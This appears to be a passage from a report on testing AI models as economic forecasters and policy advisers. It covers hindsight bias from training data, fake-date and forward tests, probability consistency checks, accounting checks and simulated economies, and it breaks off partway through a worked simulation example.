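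Models recall figures well but unevenly. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without web access, for quarterly US statistics going back to the 1940s, and averaged ten answers to each question. For the 2010s, the typical error was 0.07 percentage points for unemployment, 0.15 for inflation and 1.07 for economic growth. For growth in the 1970s, it was 3.5 points.

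Statisticians revise growth figures for years, and the model mixed up the versions. When Crane and his colleagues asked for the revised figure, the answers behaved like an average weighted 59 percent on the revised figure and 41 percent on the first published one. When they asked for the first published figure, the revised one still had a weight of 34 percent. The OECD overestimated spare capacity in 2021 partly because it relied on figures that were later revised. In a backtest of policy advice, a model that has learned a blend of old and new figures does not face the problem that the OECD's economists faced.

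Crane and colleagues also tested whether later data influenced the model's estimates of past growth. They asked the model for growth in a given quarter, told it not to use later data, and compared its errors with the *next* quarter's surprise, which is actual growth minus what professional forecasters had expected. Nobody could have known that surprise in advance. From 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, each extra point of surprise growth was associated with an estimate for the earlier quarter that was 0.16 points higher. The pattern appears only after adjusting for recent growth and the forecasters' expectations, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

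Even a model that tried to ignore everything after a given date would need to know what had been published by then. For each day in a 60-week period starting in January 2014, the researchers asked the model which month the latest release covered for each of 13 indicators. On 20.2 percent of days, most answers for at least one indicator cited figures that had not come out yet. The rate for any single indicator was below 7 percent, but an adviser uses many indicators at once. Telling the model to be less cautious made its answers more accurate for construction spending and less accurate for consumer prices.

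### Good in simulation, poor in real time

Running the same model on past dates and on the real future can show how much hindsight inflates its forecasting record. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) did this in *ChatMacro* with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Every hour from 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025, they asked it to forecast US inflation for the current month and the next twelve. In October 2025 they asked it the same question with earlier dates, from January 2019 to April 2024. Both prompts told the model to use only information available on the stated date. They compared its current-month estimates with those of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland.

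| | Typical error, GPT-4 Turbo (points) | Typical error, Cleveland Fed (points) | Ratio of mean squared errors | Wrong direction, GPT-4 Turbo (%) | Wrong direction, Cleveland Fed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, up to April 2023 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 2.2 | 24 | 18 |
| Simulated, May 2023 to April 2024 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 12.8 | 67 | 8 |
| Live, May 2024 to June 2025 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 7.3 | 54 | 15 |

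The first row covers months that were probably in the training text. GPT-4 Turbo's error was smaller in the live test, but inflation had calmed by then and was easier to forecast. The Cleveland Fed's typical error fell by two thirds between the first row and the last, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell by only about 40 percent. In the live months, GPT-4 Turbo got the direction of change wrong 7 times out of 13. Its decline relative to the Cleveland Fed after the cutoff is consistent with the jump in Gemini 1.5 Pro's error that Gürdal and Torul found in *Silicon Experts*.

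One group of simulated inflation forecasts looks like a direct leak of the actual outcome. When the prompt was dated May 2021, 17.5 percent of the forecasts for May 2022 were exactly 8.6 percent, although inflation had not exceeded 5 percent in the previous ten years. Inflation in May 2022 turned out to be 8.53 percent by the researchers' measure, and headlines reported it as 8.6 percent.

Memory of outcomes may not explain the whole gap. GPT-4 Turbo had no web access, so in the live test it lacked both hindsight and the news of the past year. Its forecasts for the year ahead barely changed from month to month, regardless of how inflation moved. When Alam and colleagues added the top ten Bing search results to the prompt, the forecasts varied more but were not necessarily more accurate.

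These results cast doubt on earlier successes. Faria e Castro and Leibovici (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts*, found that Google's PaLM beat professional forecasters in most years from 2019 to 2023, but the model's training data could have included the outcomes for that period.

Hindsight may affect even tasks that involve no forecasting. Wendy Dunn and Nitish Sinha of the Federal Reserve Board, with Ellen Meade and Raakin Kabir, had experts label the topics discussed in the minutes of the Fed's interest-rate meetings, then asked models to do the same. The models did extremely well on text from before 2025 and much worse on new minutes. The researchers think leaked information explains part of their success on the older text. The study is on the programme for the American Economic Association's *Large Language Models in Macroeconomics* session, due in January 2027.

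Another study in the same session simulates the Fed's rate-setting committee with a team of AI agents. In a backtest of 215 meetings from 2000 to 2026, the simulation came within a quarter of a percentage point of the actual interest rate 93 percent of the time. Even leaving hindsight aside, this is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always predicted no change would have scored nearly as well. The Fed has moved its rate by more than a quarter point at only about one meeting in ten.

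### Changing the date

A model that uses no information from after a cutoff date should make the same forecast whether the prompt places an economic situation in 2005 or in 2030. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) uses this idea as a test. One prompt instructs the model to use no knowledge from after 15 May 2002, apart from the statistics supplied. It gives the current date as 15 May 2005, the Fed's interest rate as 3.0 percent, growth as 3.6 percent and inflation as 3.5 percent, and requests a forecast of the interest rate a year later. A second prompt has the same cutoff and figures but gives the current date as 15 February 2030.

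The tester collects 100 forecasts from each prompt. Suppose 60 of the forecasts for the real date are below 5 percent, compared with 85 of those for the fake date, a gap of 25 percentage points. The test uses the largest such gap at any cutoff. To see whether chance could explain it, the tester shuffles all 200 forecasts into two random groups, measures the gap again and repeats this 10,000 times. Fewer than 1 percent of shuffles would produce a gap of 25 points, so the model would fail.

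Eliseev and Seleznev call this version, with its cutoff three years before the real date, test I. Test II sets the cutoff at the real date, and also detects what they call context bias. A model knows about the speeches, policy measures and worries of May 2005 even though they are not in the prompt, but it will have no such background on a new shock. If a model passes test I and fails test II, context bias is the likely reason. If it fails both, test II cannot separate context bias from hindsight.

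The researchers tested three leading open models of 2025, Kimi K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, on interest rates, inflation and growth at 80 dates from 2005 to 2025. None passed either test. For the 2005 prompt, Kimi K2 gave a sensible account of the Fed's usual quarter-point increases and arrived at 5.0 percent, the actual rate in May 2006. That answer alone doesn't show whether the model reasoned its way to the number or remembered it and then justified it.

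A model might also fail for other reasons. It might associate 2030 with science fiction, or misread the prompt and treat the forecast date as the cutoff. To check how much dates matter on their own, Eliseev and Seleznev set the cutoff close to the models' release and moved the forecast date as far as 2035. The forecasts shifted a little, but mostly much less than they did between real and fake dates. Passing would not rule out leaked information either, because the same leak could influence both sets of forecasts.

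Giving a model a fake date can show that it recommends higher interest rates in 2021 but not under identical conditions in 2031. If the model recommends wage insurance because of studies published after the period being tested, changing the date will not reveal this, since the model will favour the policy whatever the date.

### Checking whether accuracy rises with memory

In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) measure a model's memory separately and then check whether it improves the forecasts. They first give the model a company and a date and ask whether the share price went up or down that day, with no other information to reason from and "unknown" as an allowed answer. A model assigns a probability to each possible word before producing one, so they add the probabilities of "up" and "down" to measure the model's confidence that it knows the outcome.

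On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318 percent. Given only the company and the date, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B assigned a probability of 0.9999 to the shares going up. A backtest that showed the model the loan headline and asked for a forecast might therefore have tested only the model's memory.

The researchers then collect ordinary forecasts from headlines and fit the equation

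*Y* = *a* + *b* × *F* + *c* × *K* + *d* × (*F* × *K*) + error,

where *Y* is the actual return, *F* is the model's forecast and *K* is the probability that it claims to know the outcome. If the forecasts come from reasoning alone, they should be about equally informative whether *K* is high or low, and *d* should be near zero. A positive *d* means that forecasts are more informative where the model remembers more, which is a sign of look-ahead bias.

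For Llama 3.3 70B, *d* was positive. On average, a forecast one step more favourable was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher, and a one-standard-deviation increase in *K* added 0.067 points to that difference, or about a third. In a second application, which used company earnings calls to predict investment, the addition was about 12 percent. In both cases the effect disappeared for dates after the model's cutoff of December 2023. This supports the researchers' account, but less strongly than it seems to, because *K* fell almost to zero after the cutoff and left little variation from which to estimate *d*.

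A tester could adapt the method to verdicts on policy. To test the model's memory, the tester would name only a policy, a country and a year, and ask whether the policy raised employment. The tester would then check whether the model's estimates of policy effects are more accurate for the policies where it answered this question confidently. This would take hundreds of policies whose effects have been evaluated. It also requires access to the model's word probabilities, which companies do not always provide.

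### When memory makes no measurable difference

Memory of an outcome may not improve a forecast. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, measured both memory and forecasting in seven small and medium-sized open models from 2024. They gave each model a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether US growth had been above 2 percent. They scored the answers by the chance that a model rated a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

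The comparison group was point-in-time models, language models trained only on text from before a fixed date. One whose training text ended in 2011 scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 on, although that text could not have contained the answers. Learned generalizations about good and bad times can evidently produce a score above 0.5, so 0.5 is the wrong baseline for detecting memory. The seven modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83 on all the quarters. Six of them clearly beat a series of point-in-time models in which each question went to a version with a cutoff before the quarter in question.

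Next, the researchers had the models read the Fed's statements and minutes and fed the results into a statistical estimate of current-quarter growth. The typical error with the modern models ranged from 0.9 percent larger to 3.4 percent smaller than with the point-in-time series, but none of these differences was distinguishable from zero.

Hindsight could still distort backtests despite this result. The comparison covered 50 quarters and could reliably detect only a gain of 8.8 to 13.1 percent or more, so it would have missed a modest benefit from memory. The models also only interpreted documents for another forecasting method, which predicted growth no better than the historical average, whereas in the fake date tests they made the forecasts themselves. A backtest of policy advice on ten episodes would have even less power to detect hindsight from its scores, which is a good reason to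 measure memory directly.

Arunkumar and colleagues also found that stated cutoffs can mislead. The last Fed document in OLMo 2's searchable training text dated from November 2022, a year before the model's official cutoff. OpenAI has given two cutoffs for GPT-4 Turbo, April and December 2023. It is safer to count only events after a model's release as unseen.

### Models that stop at a date

Point-in-time models remove the need to make a model forget. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series with a cutoff at the end of each year from 1999 to 2024. *DATEDGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents twelve models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Two other projects go back much further. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, and *Introducing talkie* (Levine,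 Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained on text from before 1931.

All four projects had to keep modern knowledge out of both the large body of text a model first learns from and the example questions and answers it learns from next. Luo and his colleagues therefore limited each of TypewriterLM's example answers to words from the historical document it was based on, plus a short list of common words such as "the".

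Later information still leaks into the training data because old books contain modern library stamps and editors' introductions, and some documents have the wrong date. An early version of Talkie clearly had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws, and the current version has some details of the Second World War. ChronoGPT-Instruct did better on a simple check, in which no version named a president elected after its cutoff.

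But that check also shows how weak the models are. When asked who took office as president in 2009, the version with a 2016 cutoff answered George W. Bush, and its answer for 2017 began with Martin Luther King. The table gives other signs of this weakness. The number of parameters, the values a model adjusts as it learns, is a rough measure of its size.

| | Parameters (billions) | Training text ends | Performance |
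|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT-Instruct | about 1.5 | Each year, 1999–2024 | Wins 13 to 17% of comparisons with a small chat model from 2024 |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 | Each year, 2013–2024 | About 23% on a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 | 1913 | 43% on easy school science questions |
| Talkie | 13 | 1930 | 56% on the same science questions |

Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scores 77 percent on those science questions. Some of the gap reflects questions that would have puzzled anyone in 1913, but Levine and colleagues found that Talkie trailed a modern model of the same design even after they removed such questions. Yakura and colleagues kept the main task in their experiment with Talkie short, partly because it is less coherent than leading models in long conversations. A model with that limitation could not work as an agent that gathers data and writes a policy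 memo.

The best use of these models so far is to measure hindsight in tasks simple enough for them. Yan and colleagues had DatedGPT classify 61,290 news headlines as good or bad for a company's shares. When each year's headlines went to the version with a cutoff in the previous year, a typical increase in the signal was associated with a next-day return 0.28 percentage points higher. The figure rose to 0.33 when all the headlines went to the newest version, whose training data could have included the outcomes. With so many headlines, researchers can detect a small hindsight effect that would not show up in 50 quarters of growth data.

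He and colleagues argue that their models give a conservative lower bound. If a weak model can predict something without hindsight, then hindsight isn't needed to explain a strong model's success up to that level. This works for classifying headlines. On policy advice, a point-in-time model would probably fail for lack of ability, so the lower bound would be close to zero and would tell us almost nothing about the systems a government might use.

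An early training cutoff removes ideas as well as outcomes. TypewriterLM could be tested on the arrival of dial telephones because its training data omits what happened to the operators. But the data also omits the theory that total spending determines employment, which Keynes published in 1936. If the model gave poor advice, the tester could not tell whether the cause was its small size, its outdated economics or the difficulty of the problem, and only the difficulty would also affect a strong modern adviser.

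### Testing on events that have not happened

A forward test removes hindsight without weakening the adviser, because the model answers before anyone knows the outcome. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test, LiveMacroEval, which covers 16 US indicators, including growth, inflation, unemployment and housing starts. The agents search the web and make nowcasts, which are estimates of a figure for the current or just-completed period before its official release. They update these estimates every hour until the figure comes out. As a check, the researchers let the agents continue for five days after the release, and the nowcasts jumped to the published figure.

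The main score compares each agent with the Bloomberg consensus, the median estimate of a panel of professional economists. Share prices react when a release differs from that consensus, so the researchers translated each agent's disagreement with it into a predicted movement of the stock market. They then compared this with the actual movement around the release:

score = (*E*ᶜ − *E*ᵃ) / (*E*ᶜ + *E*ᵃ),

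where *E*ᶜ is the sum of squared prediction errors for the consensus and *E*ᵃ is the same sum for the agent. Positive scores beat the consensus. Share prices also move for many other reasons, which pulls every score towards zero.

For figures released between December 2025 and early May 2026, GPT-5 scored +0.004, a tie with the professional consensus. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models scored modestly below it. An agent that copied the consensus would score exactly zero, so the tie would mean little if GPT-5 had done that. The researchers ran three tests and found no evidence of copying. GPT-5 did best on production. Across the four agents, consumer prices, retail sales and a second price index accounted for 87 percent of the average shortfall.

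The way the agents are organized may also matter. In July and August 2026, the researchers compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone with a team of agents built on the same model, one of which checked the others' work. The single agent scored −0.080 and was right about the direction of the surprise in 38 percent of releases. The team scored +0.020, was right in 54 percent, and departed less from the consensus. Two months of releases are too few to establish whether organization makes a difference. Distinguishing a 54 percent success rate from chance would take about 1,200 independent releases, or more than six years of releases for all 16 indicators.

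The tie with the consensus is compatible with *ChatMacro* because the two studies tested different systems. Alam and colleagues tested an older model that could not look anything up, while GPT-5 could search for the latest data. In both studies, the Cleveland Fed forecast inflation better than the language models did. LiveMacroEval shows that language models can produce good live forecasts, but *ChatMacro* shows that a good backtest does not guarantee them.

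### Forward tests of advice

A nowcast covers only a small part of what an adviser does. The month being estimated is usually over or nearly over, and much of the relevant data is already public. Accurate nowcasts help with diagnosis, but advice on an automation shock also requires a forecast for years ahead, an estimate of what a policy would change and a judgment about goals. An agent could track the unemployment rate perfectly and still be unable to predict whether retraining would lower it.

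Testers could also run forward tests on claims about policy. Governments and universities regularly run trials of training courses, wage subsidies and cash payments, and publish the results years later. A tester could ask the adviser to predict a trial's effect before anyone knows the results, so that the adviser could not have read them, and apply the interval score once they are published.

Waiting for results is slow, and the adviser may be out of service before they arrive. Testers can reduce the delay by choosing trials that have finished but not yet reported. They can also keep a copy of a model with downloadable weights and run it again later with web access turned off. But trials mostly cover small programmes in a normal economy, so even an adviser with an excellent record on them would be untested on policies that affect a whole country during a large shock.

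## Checking whether the advice is consistent

Forward tests take years, and backtests rely on past shocks that may not resemble the next one. A consistency check avoids both problems by testing whether answers to logically or economically related questions are consistent. Suppose an adviser gives a 60 percent chance that US labour force participation will be below 58 percent in 2050, and in another session gives a 60 percent chance that it will be 58 percent or higher. These probabilities add up to 120 percent, so evaluators can tell without waiting until 2050 that at least one is wrong.

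Consistency checks can expose bad advice, because inconsistent answers cannot all be right, but they can't show that advice is good. An adviser who was certain that participation would reach 90 percent, and who answered every related question accordingly, would pass every check even if that forecast was wrong.

### Betting against a forecaster

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a general test for AI forecasters. They used ten rules from logic and probability theory, of which three matter most for policy advice. If *F* is the probability that the forecaster gives to an event, the rules are:

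| Rule | Condition |
|---|---|
| Negation | *F*(*P*) + *F*(not *P*) = 1 |
| Conditional probability | *F*(*P*) × *F*(*Q* given *P*) = *F*(*P* and *Q*) |
| Expected evidence | *F*(*P*) = *F*(*P* given *Q*) × *F*(*Q*) + *F*(*P* given not *Q*) × (1 − *F*(*Q*)) |

Under the rule of expected evidence, the least obvious of the rules, an adviser's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities it would hold after each possible report, weighted by how likely it thinks each report is. Suppose an adviser gives mass job losses a 20 percent chance and would raise that to 50 percent after a bad employment report next spring. If it gives a bad report a 25 percent chance, it must lower its probability of mass job losses to 10 percent after any other report, because 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 10 = 20. An adviser that would raise its probability after a bad report but leave it unchanged after any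 other report breaks the rule.

To measure violations of different rules on one scale, the researchers treated the forecaster's probabilities as prices and calculated how much a bettor could be sure of winning. In their imaginary market, a bettor who moves a price from *a* to *p* gains log(*p*/*a*) if the event happens and log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *a*)) if it does not. Either amount can be negative. Now let the forecaster give probability *a* to an event and *b* to its negation. The bettor moves these prices to *p* and 1 − *p*, which add up to 1, and gains

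2 log *p* − log(*a*(1 − *b*)) if the event happens, and

2 log(1 − *p*) − log((1 − *a*)*b*) if it does not.

The guaranteed profit is largest when the two amounts are equal, which gives

*V* = −2 log(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, *V* is about 0.01, and the researchers counted any violation at least that large as a failure. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but their *V* is about 0.057. This strictness suits advice on rare disasters, where the difference between a 1 percent and an 11 percent risk matters a great deal.

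Paleka and his colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini. The questions came from forecasting websites and news articles, and all concerned events after the models' cutoffs. On the website questions, o1-mini failed the negation check 58 percent of the time, the conditional check 41 percent and the expected-evidence check 47 percent.

More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. Across all ten rules, the correlation between *V* and the Brier score was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The conditional check had the strongest correlations with the Brier score, at 0.92 and 0.71. The negation check was an unreliable predictor of accuracy, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Stronger models are probably better at both consistency and forecasting, which would explain part of the link. The researchers also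 had few forecasters to compare.

They also tried to make GPT-4o mini more accurate by replacing its forecasts with the bettor's corrected prices, which forced it to be consistent. It became more consistent on the rules they enforced, but it did not reliably improve on the other rules or in accuracy, perhaps because the correction adds no information about the world. For example, the formula changes forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation to about 0.45 and 0.55. The new pair always scores slightly better on the logarithmic scale, but if the event happens, the forecast for the event itself is worse than before. Even a forecaster who answers 50 percent to every question would pass the negation and expected-evidence checks.

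### Tests on newer models

Newer models still contradict themselves, though the best do so much less than the others. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on share prices. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that wins whatever happens.) The models saw 60 days of a share's returns and gave probabilities for 14 overlapping outcomes on the next day, with a separate session for each probability. In one bad case, the answers were 40.0 percent for a small fall, 38.3 percent for a small rise and 81.7 percent for one or the other, although the first two add up to only 78.3 percent.

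A bettor's guaranteed profit averaged 0.2 cents per dollar staked against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. The models ranked similarly on consistency and accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. But they differed little in accuracy, and the training data for some may have included the outcomes.

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions to GPT-OSS-120B. When they asked about all 14 outcomes in one prompt, the inconsistency almost disappeared. A finance ministry may ask about tax revenue one week and a labour ministry about jobs the next, so a tester should also ask in separate sessions. The model was less consistent when questions linked two shares or several days. It was also less consistent on questions about a single day two, five or ten years ahead, where the guaranteed profit was 0.7 to 0.8 cents. Nobody can score those forecasts for accuracy yet, and the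 same is true of advice on automation.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven newer models on the law of total probability, which extends the expected-evidence rule to any number of cases. One question asks whether a textile plant will close, given conflicting reports from sources with different track records. Suppose a newspaper has a 25.8 percent chance of being a careful source. If the plant has an 11.4 percent chance of closing when the paper is careful and 37.4 percent when it is careless, the overall chance must be

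0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307.

Potash asked for each number separately and compared each model's direct answer with the total implied by its other answers. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The other five models had larger gaps, especially when the evidence was in words instead of numbers and the answer depended on several linked claims, as it does in most policy memos.

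Potash also tested some questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from lasting contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average, but GLM's mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, while Gemini's tended to persist. Averaging several answers would therefore shrink GLM's gaps but leave much of Gemini's contradiction in place. Longer reasoning on a question did not make the answers more consistent.

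A large gap between a model's direct answer and the total from its parts is a useful warning of error. Within each model, the direct answers with the largest gaps had two to five times the error of those with the smallest. This is partly because two different answers cannot both be right. But the gap does not show which answer is closer to the truth. When the two were far apart, the total from the parts was closer 64 percent of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 28 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5.

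### Probabilities across scenarios

The same arithmetic applies to advice on an automation shock. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave slow, moderate and rapid AI progress average probabilities of 38.6, 47.4 and 14.0 percent. Suppose an adviser accepts these and expects mean participation of 61 percent after slow progress, 60 after moderate and 55 after rapid. The overall mean must then be

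0.386 × 61 + 0.474 × 60 + 0.140 × 55 ≈ 59.7 percent.

A memo that gives 58 percent instead would pass a simple range check, because 58 lies between 55 and 61. But if the scenario forecasts and the ratio of the slow to the moderate probability stay the same, a mean of 58 implies a 45 percent chance of rapid progress. In the earlier example of retraining and an income transfer, the better choice switched at about 21 percent, so the memo's forecast and its stated probabilities would support different policies. A tester should allow for rounding, but rounding to whole numbers can explain a gap of only about one point, and the gap here is 1.7 points.

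Medians need not satisfy this rule. If participation were certain to be 61, 60 and 55 percent in the three cases, the overall median would be 60, because the 14 percent chance of 55 and the 47.4 percent chance of 60 add up to more than 50 percent. If rapid progress cut participation to 40 percent instead of 55, the median would still be 60, but the mean would fall to 57.6.

For example, the economists' published median forecasts for 2050 in the survey were 59.2, 57.0 and 55.0 percent in the three scenarios. The weighted average of these is 57.6, but the overall median was 58.3. Each economist could still have been consistent, partly because a different economist may have given the middle answer to each question. One person's overall median must still lie between their lowest and highest scenario medians, but this is a weak test.

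Asking for the probability of a definite event, such as participation below 58 percent in 2050, is better because the overall probability must exactly equal the average across scenarios, weighted by how likely each scenario is. If the answers are 10, 20 and 70 percent in the three scenarios, the overall answer should be 23 percent.

These checks need care when the condition is a policy. Governments often adopt wage subsidies because a shock has hit, so learning that a government has adopted them is evidence that employment will be low, even if the subsidies help. An adviser can correctly forecast low employment when told that a government has adopted subsidies, and higher employment when asked what would happen if it adopted them. The rules above apply to the first kind of question, and a tester who mixes the two will report false contradictions.

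Models sometimes mix them up too. In one of Potash's questions, technicians had mostly used slow charging on batteries from one production line, whose slow-charged batteries lasted better. DeepSeek V4-Pro had to estimate how many batteries would hold their capacity if all were charged slowly. It answered 67.35 percent, which was the rate among those that *had* been charged slowly. The right answer was 60.5 percent, and the model's own answers to the related questions implied exactly that. GLM 5.3 made the same kind of mistake on the same batteries. Such mistakes were rare, but similar ones about wage subsidies could make a useful policy look harmful.

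### Growth rates and budgets

Accounting checks use relationships that hold by definition. Output is hours worked times output per hour, so, to a close approximation,

growth in output = growth in hours + growth in output per hour.

A memo on rapid automation might describe a fall in participation from 62 to 55 percent over 25 years and predict that output per hour will grow by 2.5 percent a year and output by 3 percent. Those two growth rates require total hours to grow by about 0.5 percent a year. But the fall in participation shrinks the labour force by about 0.5 percent a year if the adult population stays the same, since (55/62)^(1/25) ≈ 0.995. Total hours then shrink at the same rate if the unemployment rate and the working week don't change either.

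With hours shrinking, output can grow by only about 2 percent a year. After 25 years, the economy would be 64 percent larger, rather than the 109 percent the memo implies. An income transfer that looks affordable in the memo would have to be paid for by an economy about a fifth smaller than the memo's.

An unstated assumption that the adult population will grow by about 1 percent a year would close the gap. A tester should ask about such assumptions before marking the memo wrong. But the rest of the memo must then use the same growth rate, including in its estimate of how many people will receive the transfer.

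The survey's medians for 2050 pass this check reasonably well. The growth rates in the table are annual averages for the late 2040s. The last column shows how fast hours would fall if the only cause were the forecast drop in participation between 2030 and 2050.

| Scenario | Output growth (%) | Growth in output per hour (%) | Implied growth in hours (%) | Effect of participation alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
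| Slow | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Moderate | 2.8 | 3.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Rapid | 3.5 | 4.0 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

Small changes in population, unemployment and the working week could explain the differences between the last two columns. The columns can only match roughly, because the figures are medians across people. Definitions can also cause small gaps, because the most widely quoted US figure for output per hour covers businesses but not government, while GDP covers both.

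The memo's predictions about pay can also be checked against its predictions about the labour share, which falls whenever hourly pay grows more slowly than output per hour. If hourly pay stagnated while output per hour grew by 2.5 percent a year for 25 years, the labour share would fall from 55.5 percent to about 30. A memo that predicts both could not consistently predict a labour share of 45 percent, the economists' median for the rapid scenario, because that would require pay to grow by about 1.6 percent a year.

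The taxes, spending cuts and borrowing proposed in the memo must also add up to the cost of the plan. Paying $12,000 a year to 250 million adults costs $3 trillion a year. A 15 percent sales tax raises that much if people spend $20 trillion a year on taxed goods and services. If the plan exempts food, rent and health care, and only $12 trillion of taxed spending is left, the tax raises $1.8 trillion. The memo must then include another $1.2 trillion in taxes, spending cuts or borrowing.

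An adviser can also contradict itself by borrowing figures from different sources. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares official US budget projections, expects labour force participation of roughly 62.2 percent in 2050, according to a summary by Karger and colleagues. If a memo forecasts 55 percent but copies its tax revenue from the official projections, its revenue figure includes taxes from about 12 percent of the official projected labour force that the memo's own forecast excludes. An AI agent that collects numbers from many documents could easily make this mistake, and fact-checking each number separately would not reveal it.

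### Wording, order and politics

Stability checks test whether the advice changes when a relevant fact changes and stays the same otherwise. The advice should not depend on the wording of the question, the order of the options or what the adviser knows about the user's politics.

Wording still affects models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy differed dramatically depending on whether a negation was a prefix, as in "unlikely", or the word "not", although the meaning was the same. Irrelevant remarks can also matter. When Andrews and Sarkar added a note from the user to their questions about share prices, GPT-OSS-120B became less consistent, in some cases by a factor of ten. Notes about having had coffee and about the phone's battery being at 70 percent both had this effect. In one of the most harmful notes, the user admitted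 knowing little about forecasting, then offered a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent, the kind of guess ministers often volunteer.

To test whether the order of options affects the advice, a tester can rotate a menu of six policies so that each appears once in every position. The tester should run each version many times. Suppose an adviser recommends retraining in 14 of 20 runs when it comes first and in 8 of 20 when it comes last. Chance could well explain that difference, but it would be a very unlikely explanation if the counts were 70 and 40 out of 100.

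Choices can also contradict each other. An adviser might prefer retraining to wage insurance, wage insurance to an income transfer, and the transfer to retraining. It then has no best option, and if a minister compares the policies two at a time, the result will depend on which pair comes first. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) develops tests of rational choice that, like the tests of probabilities, do not require known outcomes.

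To check whether a user's politics change the advice, the tester can give the adviser the same scenario twice, once with a former trade union leader as the minister asking and once with a minister who campaigned for lower taxes. The forecast of how many people would stop working under a basic income should be the same both times. The recommendation is harder to judge, because a minister's politics are evidence of what the minister wants. If the scenario states the government's goals, the adviser has no reason to infer them from the minister's politics. The explanation may still differ, since people with different backgrounds have different questions.

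An adviser that always recommended retraining would pass all of these checks, just as a forecaster who always answers 50 percent passes the negation check. The tester therefore also has to change facts that matter, and write down beforehand how the advice should change. For example, the adviser should favor immediate income support more if jobs disappear over two years instead of ten. A good set of tests includes both relevant and irrelevant changes, so that an adviser can't score well by never changing its advice or by always changing it.

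### When a sudden change is right

A small change in the facts can justify reversing a recommendation. In the earlier example, an adviser who minimizes expected loss should recommend retraining if the chance of rapid progress is 20 percent, but the income transfer if it is 22 percent, because retraining's expected loss rises from 4.9 to 5.1, passing the transfer's loss of 5. A test that penalized every large change in advice after a small change in the facts would penalize this correct reversal.

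To tell a real threshold from erratic advice, the tester can raise the probability of rapid progress in steps from 5 to 50 percent and ask for a recommendation each time. The recommendation should switch once, near the probability at which the adviser's own estimates give the two policies equal expected losses. If it switches back and forth far from that point, the advice is erratic. Close to the threshold, the two policies are almost equally good, so it matters little which one the adviser picks, but the adviser should tell the government that the choice is close. The tester can also ask for the expected loss of each policy, which should change smoothly even where the recommendation switches.

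Adding an option can legitimately change the advice, even if the adviser does not choose the new option. In this example, the adviser minimizes the largest regret, where regret is the extra loss compared with the best available policy. The losses are again invented.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Largest regret, first two options only | Largest regret, all three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
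| Retraining | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Income transfer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Emergency plan | 20 | 20 | 1 | | 18 |

With two options, the adviser should choose retraining. Adding the emergency plan should make it switch to the transfer, even though it will not choose the plan itself, which is far too costly unless progress is rapid. If progress is rapid, the plan would work so well that the regret from having chosen retraining would be much larger. Some economists consider this switch a good reason to reject the rule. An adviser that stated the rule in advance has still applied it correctly, but the same switch would contradict a claim to minimize expected loss.

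An agent that searches the web may find different data each time it runs. If it finds a report of rising layoffs in one run but not in another, it may be right to give different advice. A tester who wants to check the agent's reasoning should therefore give it the same documents in both runs. A separate test with open searches can then measure how much the advice depends on what the agent happens to find.

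## Scoring advice in simulated economies

Unlike a consistency check, a simulator can identify good advice, at least for an artificial economy. A simulator is a computer model of an economy in which a tester can try a policy under any number of shocks and score the results against a known answer for each. The tester runs the model with the policy, then runs it again without the policy from the same starting point and with the same shocks. The difference between the two runs is the policy's exact effect in that economy.

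### One round of a test

Suppose automation has pushed unemployment in a simulated country to 7 percent, while inflation is 2 percent. The government wants 4 percent unemployment and 2 percent inflation, and scores each quarter with the loss function

*L* = (*π* − 2)² + *w* × (*u* − 4)²,

where *π* is inflation, *u* is unemployment and *w* is the weight on unemployment. In this invented economy, each one-point cut in the interest rate lowers unemployment by half a point in the next quarter and raises inflation by half a point. With *w* = 1, the results are:

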